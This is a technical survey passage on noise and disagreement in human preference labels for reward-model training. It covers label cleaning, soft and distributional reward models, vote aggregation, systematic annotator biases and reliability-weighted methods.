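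The judges in PrefCleanBench were not fully independent of the cleaners. The main gold reward model was not on the committee, but one of the two additional judges came from the same family as a committee member. GPT-4o both cleaned data for one method and compared the final answers for every method. Cleaning can also affect the test set. Yeh and colleagues report 72% accuracy for a model trained on the original data and 83% for one trained on cleaned data, each on "its test set". If they cleaned the second test set in the same way, it would contain fewer of the labels that models find hard to predict.

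Some results count against a purely circular explanation. If using the same judge to clean the labels and compare the answers guaranteed a good score, removing the labels that GPT-4o rejected should have done best when GPT-4o was the judge. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won or tied against the uncleaned policy.

| Who rejected the removed labels | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
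|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 67.5% | 73.0% | 47.0% |
| Majority of committee | 70.5% | 65.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |

GPT-4o gave the committee's method the higher score on three of the four datasets. Majority removal also helped on Anthropic's dialogues, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, according to both additional gold reward models. Their results conflicted on UltraFeedback, where the measured changes were small.

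Human judgements are better evidence, but there are few of them. The fewer committee votes a label received, the more likely Yeh and colleagues' annotators were to favour the response that the original annotator had rejected. In the later benchmark, Yeh and Li report that people who compared answers to 50 prompts from Anthropic's dataset largely agreed with GPT-4o. This agreement supports using GPT-4o to judge those answers, but it does not show how many of the removed labels were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels they cannot measure how many mistakes a method misses or how many correct labels it removes.

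### Bringing human judgement back into cleaning

People can reduce the circularity by checking the labels that models flag. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to reconsider any label that every reward model rejects, which would be about 12,000 of the 169,000 pairs in Anthropic's dataset. They also suggest assigning extra annotators to pairs on which the models disagree, and they recommend a "both are bad" option, which would let annotators identify many unsuitable pairs during data collection. The small set of clean labels in Pan and colleagues' CleanRM serves a similar purpose.

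Automated checks are much cheaper than human review. Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o can check Anthropic's dataset for about $350, and that six reward models can score it in less than six hours on four H200 GPUs. Developers can therefore screen every label automatically and have people review only the uncertain ones.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined human and automated checking on a much larger scale. The team collected 40 million preference pairs and curated 26 million of them in two stages. People provided high-quality supervision, which then guided language-model judges as they processed the rest. The eight resulting reward models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On average across seven benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best existing model with 70 billion parameters, and the largest model ranked first among open reward models on all seven.

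The team also reports that its curated mixture outperformed every existing preference mixture and that tests of the curation method supported its design. The benchmarks cover objective correctness as well as general preferences. Gains on questions with verifiable answers are harder to explain by preferences shared between the models that clean the data and the models that judge the results.

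## The view that disagreement between annotators is information

Two annotators can disagree and both be accurate, because one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one. Deleting or outvoting minority labels makes sense if those labels are probably mistakes. If most disagreement instead reflects different preferences, this discards correct data, and the reward model learns the majority's preference as if everyone shared it. Researchers who see disagreement as information prefer to collect several labels per pair and train the reward model to predict how annotators' preferences are split.

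### Ten reasons for a split vote

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators chose different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. They then read samples of the divided pairs and identified ten apparent sources of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. A pair can have more than one source, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

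| Class | Source | Example of a divided pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Several valid readings | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
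| Style | Taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for different readers | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | One response rejects physical punishment of pets, the other lists "acceptable" methods | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | One response declines to work out a garbled sum, the other tries | 4% | 4% |
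| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | Two doubtful algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The last class covers response flaws that some annotators miss or consider minor. None of the ten sources of disagreement is a misclick. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences rather than mistakes.

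The number of divided pairs is weak evidence for this. If everyone agreed on the better response in every pair but each annotator recorded the wrong one 10% of the time, 34% of pairs with four labels would still show a split. The conclusion depends on the causes of the splits, which the researchers inferred by reading the pairs. Responses also differ in length in many pairs that annotators agree on, so a difference in length does not prove that it caused a split. The explanations that Yeh and colleagues collected offer some independent support, since labelling mistakes were only 2% of the sources of disagreement.

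### What a majority label discards

Suppose ten annotators judge two pairs of answers. In the first pair, six choose a brief answer and four choose a detailed one. In the second, all ten choose the same answer. A majority vote records only the winner of each pair, and training then widens the reward gap in both pairs without limit.

Training on every vote treats the pairs differently. For the first pair, with six votes for the brief answer and four against, the loss is lowest when the model gives the brief answer a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward margin of 0.41. A single soft label of 0.6 has the same effect on average. The unanimous pair keeps a target of 1. Unlike in label smoothing, each target comes from the votes on that pair.

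*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the general case for soft labels of this kind. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, so its training target should also be a distribution, and the annotators' votes together estimate that distribution better than any single vote does. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels with hard labels drawn from the same votes and finds that the two lead to different solutions, even when the average target is the same.

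Training reward models on all the votes has not taught them to recognise pairs on which annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and others on all votes, then measured the models' average confidence on new pairs.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
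|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

Using all the votes lowered the models' confidence everywhere, but they were still about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones, and less confident only on ties. This is probably because the responses in divided pairs differ visibly. A model that has learned that most people like longer answers will score the longer one much higher, even if four in ten people would disagree.

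### Simulated votes

Most existing datasets have one label per pair, and collecting nine more would be expensive. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, instead had a language model, Llama-3 70B, vote ten times on each pair, with some randomness to imitate a group of people. If $k$ of $n$ votes favour one response, the chosen response has to lead by an amount $g$ in the loss:

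$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m-g), \qquad g = \frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}$$

A 10–0 vote gives $g = 1$, a 6–4 vote gives 0.2 and an even split gives 0. At a margin of 1, the upward force is 0.50 on the unanimous pair and 0.31 on the 6–4 pair, compared with 0.27 under the ordinary loss.

The method widens the margin on agreed pairs but does not limit it on contested ones. A soft label of 0.6 would reduce a margin of 1 towards 0.41, whereas this loss keeps increasing it. The formula also ignores which response won the simulated vote. If all ten votes go against the response the human preferred, $g$ is still 1, and training pushes hardest towards that response.

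The team tested the method on 150 pairs from six datasets. Three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers compared these estimates with the reward model's predictions. Compared with a published reward model, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several valid answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. On the two datasets that neither model had trained on, it rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The team had not retrained the published model under the same conditions, so the change in the loss may not account for the whole gain. Padmakumar and colleagues also acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models reproduce the variety of human preferences.

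### Divided or indifferent

Even a perfect record of the votes may not show how much people care about the outcome. Suppose two groups of people choose between a brief and a detailed answer. In the first group, 60% firmly want the brief answer and 40% firmly want the detailed one. In the second, nobody cares much, and each person picks the brief answer 60% of the time. Both groups produce the same split of votes and a margin of 0.41. A policy that always gives the brief answer would badly disappoint 40% of the first group and hardly matter to the second.

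Asking each person twice would separate the groups, because people in the first would always repeat their choice and people in the second would repeat it only 52% of the time. Anonymous single votes cannot separate them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave each label, no estimator that minimises an average loss over the data can reliably recover how much annotators differ. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying which types of annotator exist also requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise choices. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at once, but splitting the rankings into separate pairs discards the information about which choices came from the same person.

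Large datasets seldom contain many judgements from one person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena's 240,000 votes up to January 2024 came from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. It also cites a proof that one comparison per user is not enough to recover the average value the population places on a response.

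### Reward models that predict a spread of scores

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the range to represent hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. The probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is then

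$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises minus the logarithm of this probability, as in the Bradley–Terry loss. A second version divides the range of scores into steps and predicts a probability for each.

The model can learn a response's spread from how often it beats different responses. Suppose everyone agrees that three other responses have scores of −1, 0 and 1. A response with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5 beats them 98%, 50% and 2% of the time. With a spread of 3, it beats them 63%, 50% and 37% of the time. A divisive response loses to weak responses and beats strong ones more often than an uncontroversial response with the same mean does. This works because the formula assumes that scores are normally distributed and vary independently, which the impossibility proof does not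 assume.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogues, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not show which standard each annotator used. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores the text explained. The share was 89% for a model trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the combined data. The lower share for the combined data showed that the labels followed conflicting standards.

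They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. The step-based distributional model did so on 32.1% when the researchers compared average scores, but on 13.4% when they compared the lowest 1% of each answer's range, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The harmful answers scored well under one standard and badly under the other, and the bad scores showed up at the lower end of the range. The test favours this method, however, because the conflict came from two sets of instructions and not from differences in taste.

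A wide spread can mean that people want different things or that they make mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random misjudgements as hidden context, so a response that is hard to judge can look the same as one people genuinely disagree about.

Zhang and colleagues improved the method by taking into account how strongly each annotator preferred a response. Their model treats a score difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. These fixed thresholds help to distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators who are divided. If the difference averages zero with a spread of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will declare a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. With a spread of 3, it predicts that only 13% will declare a tie and 62% will significantly prefer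 one response or the other.

The researchers measured how well each model predicted which response annotators chose and how well it detected pairs on which annotators disagreed. The detection score is the probability that the model ranks a random pair they disagreed on as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
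|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Graded labels improved detection and reversed the drop in accuracy caused by the original loss. Even at the best detection score, the model orders more than a third of such comparisons wrongly, which makes it too unreliable for deciding how to treat individual pairs.

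Pairwise labels still cannot fix the scale, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the win rates unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two coarse judgements of each response on its own: whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1 and a response has a mean of 0.5. If its spread is 0.25, 98% of people say it clears the low bar and 2% say it clears the high one. If its spread is 1, the figures are 69% and 31%. These two percentages determine both the mean and the spread.

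Fang and colleagues report that the method consistently beat the alternatives on four datasets with split votes, both in tests of the reward models and in the responses chosen with them. But the coarse judgements came from other reward models or language-model judges, which gave each response a single score, so the split votes were still the only source of information about how people differ.

Other recent methods allow for more complicated patterns of opinion. A normal distribution has one peak, so it poorly describes opinions of a response that half of people love and half dislike. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) learns the shape of the distribution with a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of reward functions so that the share scoring one response above another matches the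 share of annotators who preferred it. With five functions, three would score the brief answer higher in the 6–4 example and two would score the detailed one higher. The method does not require the annotators' identities.

### Contested pairs in a study of summaries

If contested labels were mostly noise, a reward model should do best when trained only on pairs that annotators agree about. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. In one comparison, 22 people split evenly over two summaries of a post about a road trip, while another 22-vote comparison was unanimous. Gooding and Mansoor trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set with a range of agreement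 levels, and a random selection.

The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs and learned faster. The model trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. Small summarisation policies trained on these models' scores showed the same pattern in word overlap with reference summaries.

The researchers also compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

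| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model learned most about factual consistency from agreed pairs, perhaps because annotators rarely dispute an obvious error. It learned more about coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge, from mixed pairs. The random selection did best on average across the four qualities, and the other two good sets were about equal.

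These results are evidence against discarding every contested pair, but they also show that contested pairs are a poor training set by themselves. This is expected, since an 11–11 vote does not show which summary is better. The accuracy test somewhat favoured the mixed sets, because its random pairs also had a range of agreement levels. The study also covers only one task and uses small training sets.

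### The cost of more votes, and the errors among them

With a budget of 40,000 labels, developers can label 40,000 pairs once or 4,000 pairs ten times. The first option covers more prompts, and a network can combine single labels from similar pairs. The second measures disagreement directly, but not very precisely. If 60% of people prefer the brief answer, ten annotators will fail to give it a majority 37% of the time. Four annotators will all agree 16% of the time, making the pair look uncontroversial in those cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest training a distributional model on a dataset with several labels per pair, then using it to flag divisive pairs in other data, which is cheaper.

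Collecting more votes does not remove the need to find mistakes. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, object to keeping every label, since all labelled data contain some noise. They recommend treating disagreement differently depending on the type of task. If annotators count how often a name occurs in a document, any disagreement is an error. If they judge whether a sentence is sexist, their experiences and beliefs legitimately affect the answer. Tasks such as describing an ambiguous image fall between these extremes, and clear guidelines remove some but not all of the disagreement.

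Trying to remove all disagreement between annotators can make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose researchers aimed for high agreement and wrote detailed rules. Their annotators put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend separating avoidable disagreement from the rest with a small pilot study, in which researchers check whether clearer instructions would settle each dispute.

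### A policy must still choose one response

A reward model can represent a 6–4 split perfectly and still produce a policy that almost always gives the answer the majority prefers. With a margin of 0.41 and a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the brief answer over the detailed one by about 58. If the two start out equally likely, the policy gives the brief answer 98% of the time. Someone still has to decide how the policy should treat the 40% of people who prefer the detailed answer.

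Ordinary training already makes such a decision implicitly. When all comparisons are equally common, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by total wins, a voting rule that Siththaranjan and colleagues identify as the Borda count. Suppose six of ten people rank four responses A, B, C, D, and the other four rank them B, C, D, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 80%, so B gets the highest score even though most people rank A first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, which pushes polarising responses down the ranking.

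The rule ignores how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. In a case where 80% of users find the information irrelevant and each lose one unit of value, while the other 20% each gain ten, the average benefit is 1.2 units, but four in five users vote against mentioning it. The researchers warn that weighting strong preferences more heavily is also risky, since it can favour people with extreme views. Any rule that combines votes can give annotators a reason to exaggerate, and the Borda count is known for this.

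Another possible rule is to train the policy on the lower end of each response's range. This suits safety, where a response that some people consider harmful may be worth avoiding. It suits creative writing less well, because a poem that 60% of readers love and 40% dislike would score lower than one that everybody finds adequate.

The policy can sometimes avoid choosing one interpretation by asking what the user meant or by answering several. Automated evaluations may discourage clarifying questions. On ambiguous prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge gave an average of 6.94 out of 10 to responses that asked for clarification and 8.48 to those that covered several interpretations. The judge also picked a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed (73.8%) as on those where they agreed (73.1%), so it rewarded models for taking a side.

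A personalised policy could give different people different answers, but it needs some information about the person asking. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) aims to learn the range of preferences from anonymous labels and then align the policy with an individual user. Such a policy could give the brief answer to the six people who want it and the detailed answer to the other four.

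## Whether errors in human labels are random or systematic

Some annotators choose a long answer because they want the detail, while others assume that a longer answer must be better. If a few annotators make that mistake at random, more data will outweigh it. If most make it on the same kind of question, a reward model will learn it as if it were a preference. Averaging labels, or correcting for a single flip rate, works only if errors are independent. Using other models to clean the labels works only if those models do not share the annotators' mistakes, and training on split votes makes sense only if most voters understood what they were choosing.

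### Two datasets with 20% of labels wrong

Suppose annotators compare a longer and a shorter answer to each of many questions, a fifth of them technical. In a random dataset, they reverse 20% of all labels at random. In a biased dataset, they label every ordinary question correctly, but on every technical question they choose the longer answer, which is worse. Both datasets have 20% of labels wrong. The table shows how often the majority label is right when a model can combine several labels, either from repeated votes on one pair or from single votes on very similar pairs.

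| Labels combined | Random dataset | Biased dataset, ordinary questions | Biased dataset, technical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 100% | 0% |

Common quality checks would rate the biased dataset higher. Any two of its annotators always agree, compared with 68% of the time in the random dataset. A reward model can also learn to predict every biased label, so a filter that removes surprising labels would remove nothing.

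A model that cannot recognise technical questions will learn a general preference for length instead. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in half of the ordinary pairs, and annotators also misclick on 10% of all pairs, which keeps the scores finite. The better answer then wins 90% of the time when it is longer, but only 63% when it is shorter. If the model adds $a$ to the margin for being better and $b$ for being longer, then

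$$a+b = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20, \qquad a-b = \ln\frac{0.633}{0.367} = 0.55$$

which gives $a = 1.37$ and $b = 0.83$. Between two equally good answers, the model gives the longer one a 70% chance of winning. With random misclicks alone, $b$ would be zero.

### What estimated noise rates measure

Published estimates of label noise vary widely. In the paper that introduced SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a software library for confident learning, on five public datasets and reported the share of labels it flagged. One of these datasets, SHP, draws its preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

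| Dataset | Source of labels | Number of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These percentages count labels that a classifier could not predict, which may or may not be human errors. The paper's appendix names the software but not the classifier that made the predictions, and it does not explain how the team turned preference pairs into labels. The HH-RLHF total is exactly twice the 160,800 pairs that *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) counts in the same dataset, so the classifier probably judged each response alone, as either "chosen" or "rejected". If so, a good answer that lost to a better one would look mislabeled.

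Judging each response without seeing its rival could produce a high estimate of label error even if humans made no errors. Suppose the two answers to each question are drawn at random from one pool, and annotators always pick the better one. An answer that beats 80% of the pool would still lose 20% of its comparisons. Even if the classifier could determine every answer's exact rank, confident learning would estimate that 17% of these perfect labels were wrong. If the classifier had learned nothing, the estimate would be about 50%. The 47.8% estimate for SHP may mostly reflect how hard it is to predict a comment's success without seeing the comment it was compared with.

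If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, the errors cannot all be random. A reward model that was always right would match only 61% of the labels, but Yeh and colleagues trained one that matched 72% on the test set. A model can exceed 61% only by predicting some of the errors, which it could not do if they were random.

Low estimates are no more reliable, because a habit that annotators share makes their labels easier to predict, which lowers the estimate. With a capable classifier, the estimated noise rate for the biased dataset above would be zero. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the low rates for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as evidence that the original labels can serve as ground truth in their experiments.

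The team also tested SelectiveRM on errors that were more common in one direction. When they flipped 10% of positive labels and 20% of negative ones in HelpSteer, $R^2$ was 0.334, and when they swapped the rates, it was 0.317. Both results lie between those for equal rates of 10% (0.341) and 20% (0.308). Most labels of each kind were still correct, so the test is weak evidence of how SelectiveRM would handle a bias that determines most labels on some type of question.

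### Labels that a reward model fails to learn

Revel and colleagues looked for training labels that a reward model still contradicted after training. They compared two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. The earlier model was trained on web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the later one on the same data plus HH-RLHF. The later model scored the chosen response higher on 74% of HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 57% for the earlier model. The researchers call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance".

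They also had GPT-4 Turbo label each response as helpful or not and as harmless or not. When the two responses in a pair received different labels, the labels implied a preference to compare with the annotator's.

| Did the reward model agree with the annotator? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Both models did | 48% | 86% |
| Only the later model did | 26% | 74% |
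| Only the earlier model did | 8% | 47% |
| Neither did | 18% | 34% |

When both reward models ranked a pair differently from the annotator, GPT-4 usually did too. Many of those labels may be mistakes, but the 26% is not an estimate of human error. GPT-4 rated neither response better in 73% of all pairs, and the researchers often could not tell the two responses apart themselves. Also, some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, while the researchers used one rule to combine the two.

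If a label that a model fails to learn is wrong, the error is probably random, because a model can learn a bias that annotators share. Shared biases are more likely to appear among the pairs where only the later model agreed with the annotator. Training on HH-RLHF apparently taught the later model to agree with annotators on these pairs, and GPT-4 disagreed with the annotator on 26% of those where it had a preference. These disagreements could come from shared biases, random mistakes that the later model memorised, or errors by GPT-4, and the study cannot distinguish between them.

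### Length, wording, position and fatigue

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two errors that would recur in the same direction: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer fluent answers even when they are wrong. It recommends evaluations that control for length to address the first error, and fact-checking or expert labels to address the second. It also lists fatigue, expertise and interface design among the influences on people's judgements.

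Real annotation data contain little firm evidence of these effects. Annotators in HelpSteer2 slightly preferred the second response, but that could be because the second responses were better. The steady averages recorded by Stiennon and colleagues do not rule out fatigue, because tired annotators may make more mistakes in both directions, which could leave the average unchanged.

SEAL offers some indirect evidence on polished wording. After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored eloquent responses 0.81 points higher than responses that were otherwise alike on the 19 features GPT-4 had labelled. The difference was 1.40 for the earlier model, so the training seems to have weakened the preference for eloquence. In a separate test, another language model rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The later reward model's agreement with annotators fell from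 74% to 71%, and of the features tested, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. The later model is therefore somewhat sensitive to tone, though it may not have learned this from annotators.

### Asking the same person twice

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, survey respondents who answered the same question months apart gave almost random replies. People with settled preferences should have given the same answer each time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that AI developers face the same problem. Some annotators have no opinion but answer anyway, some form an opinion on the spot from whatever seems important, and some misunderstand the task.

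Their most direct evidence comes from PRISM, whose users occasionally rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, with an average gap of 35. One user rated an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. One user gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers judged from the content that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected an opinion formed on the spot. They selected the cases because the scores differed, so the cases do not show how often people change their minds.

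The paper's wider figure for PRISM is less convincing. It counts 136 of 683 pairs of ratings on similar prompts (20%) as inconsistent, but only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, so giving them different scores was not inconsistent.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words.

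| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Annotators whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on the app and the reactor. Their changes on the app went in both directions and nearly cancelled out in the average, but the wording of the reactor prompts moved the average by 15 points, and more annotators would not have removed that gap. The two reactor prompts may not be fully equivalent, however, because one mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing an automatic shutdown. A single researcher judged them equivalent.

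According to the paper's abstract, removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average harm ratings by over 13 points. The paper's details support smaller effects. The 13.19 points are the gap in average harm ratings between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. If both halves rated the same prompts, removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points.

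To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% matches the sum of these counts if there were about 150 prompts. In that case, removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. Drawing from a random half would also have changed some close verdicts, so the result should be compared with that baseline.

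The measure of inconsistency is also a problem because it does not use repeated ratings. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt near 100 therefore counts as consistent, while someone who sensibly gives 10 to a question about prevention and 95 to a request for instructions counts as inconsistent. This could explain why "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings, which the paper interprets as a sign that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Differences between themes also accounted for more than four times as much variance in the measure as differences between annotators, as one would expect if the measure partly reflects how varied each theme's prompts are.

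The PRISM and reactor examples are evidence that some people's judgements are unstable. The harm averages are weaker evidence that those judgements shift in a consistent direction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

### Models of unreliable annotators

Annotators sometimes lack the time or knowledge to judge an answer properly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that an annotator examines a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise labels it at random. In the paper's simplified version, $\eta$ is the same for every pair. An annotator who is careful 60% of the time labels the other 40% of pairs at random, and half of those labels, or 20% of the total, are the opposite of what the annotator would have chosen with care. This is the random-flip model with a separate flip rate for each annotator.

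Another approach gives each annotator a separate value of $\beta$, the number that multiplied the score difference in Sun and colleagues' simulation. If one response scores 1 point higher than the other, an annotator with a $\beta$ of 2 chooses it 88% of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that each annotator's $\beta$ is the same in all contexts, so it cannot describe someone who judges recipes well and medical advice badly. The formula also cannot describe an annotator who reliably picks the longer, worse answer to a technical question, because the better response is always the more likely choice when $\beta$ is positive.

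*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses several annotators' labels to estimate their reliability and the true preferences together. Methods like this usually start from provisional answers, give more weight to the annotators who match them best, and repeat. This one also estimates how often each annotator mistakes one option for the other, so it can represent a bias such as favouring whichever response comes first. The resulting weights determine how strongly each pair affects training.

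Shared mistakes can mislead a method that weights labelers by their estimated reliability. Suppose two laypeople and a specialist label 100 questions, 20 of them technical. The specialist labels all 100 correctly. The laypeople both choose the longer, worse answer on every technical question and label the rest correctly. If the method starts from a majority vote, it rates the laypeople 100% reliable and the specialist 80%. It then gives the specialist less weight in the next round, which preserves the error.

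*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* applies forward correction with a separate weight for each comparison, equal to one minus its flip rate. These weights could be set to treat any label as an error, so the method depends on most comparisons being reliable and adjusts only the minority that do not fit. In the biased dataset, 80% of comparisons are reliable, but a network that recognises technical questions can fit the other 20% just as well, so the method does not correct them.

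### A design that would separate the causes

Repeating questions is a cheap first step. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that annotators judge 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between, which adds roughly 5–10% to the cost. For important datasets, they suggest repeating 20–30% of items after one or two weeks and varying the wording and order.

Asking annotators to label the same pairs again is not enough to distinguish misclicks from guesses. If an annotator misclicks on 20% of pairs, two answers to the same pair will match 68% of the time. The same is true if the annotator has a firm view on 36% of pairs and guesses on the rest. A third answer does not help, because all three match 52% of the time in both cases. A better test is to show annotators their conflicting answers and ask which one they meant. Someone who misclicked should know at once, while someone who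 guessed will have no clear reply.

Collecting more labels for the same responses doesn't reveal biases that annotators share, so researchers would have to vary the responses. They could pad an answer without adding information, make its tone more confident or swap the order of the two answers, and randomly assign annotators to the different versions. A consistent shift in the votes would then be caused by the change. To test whether preferring the padded answer is a mistake, they could tell annotators that the extra text adds nothing new and see who still chooses it. They could also plant a factual error in the more fluent answer and compare the annotators' choices with those of specialists who have time to check. Shuffling the order of the pairs for each annotator would show whether errors become more common late in a session, which would indicate fatigue.

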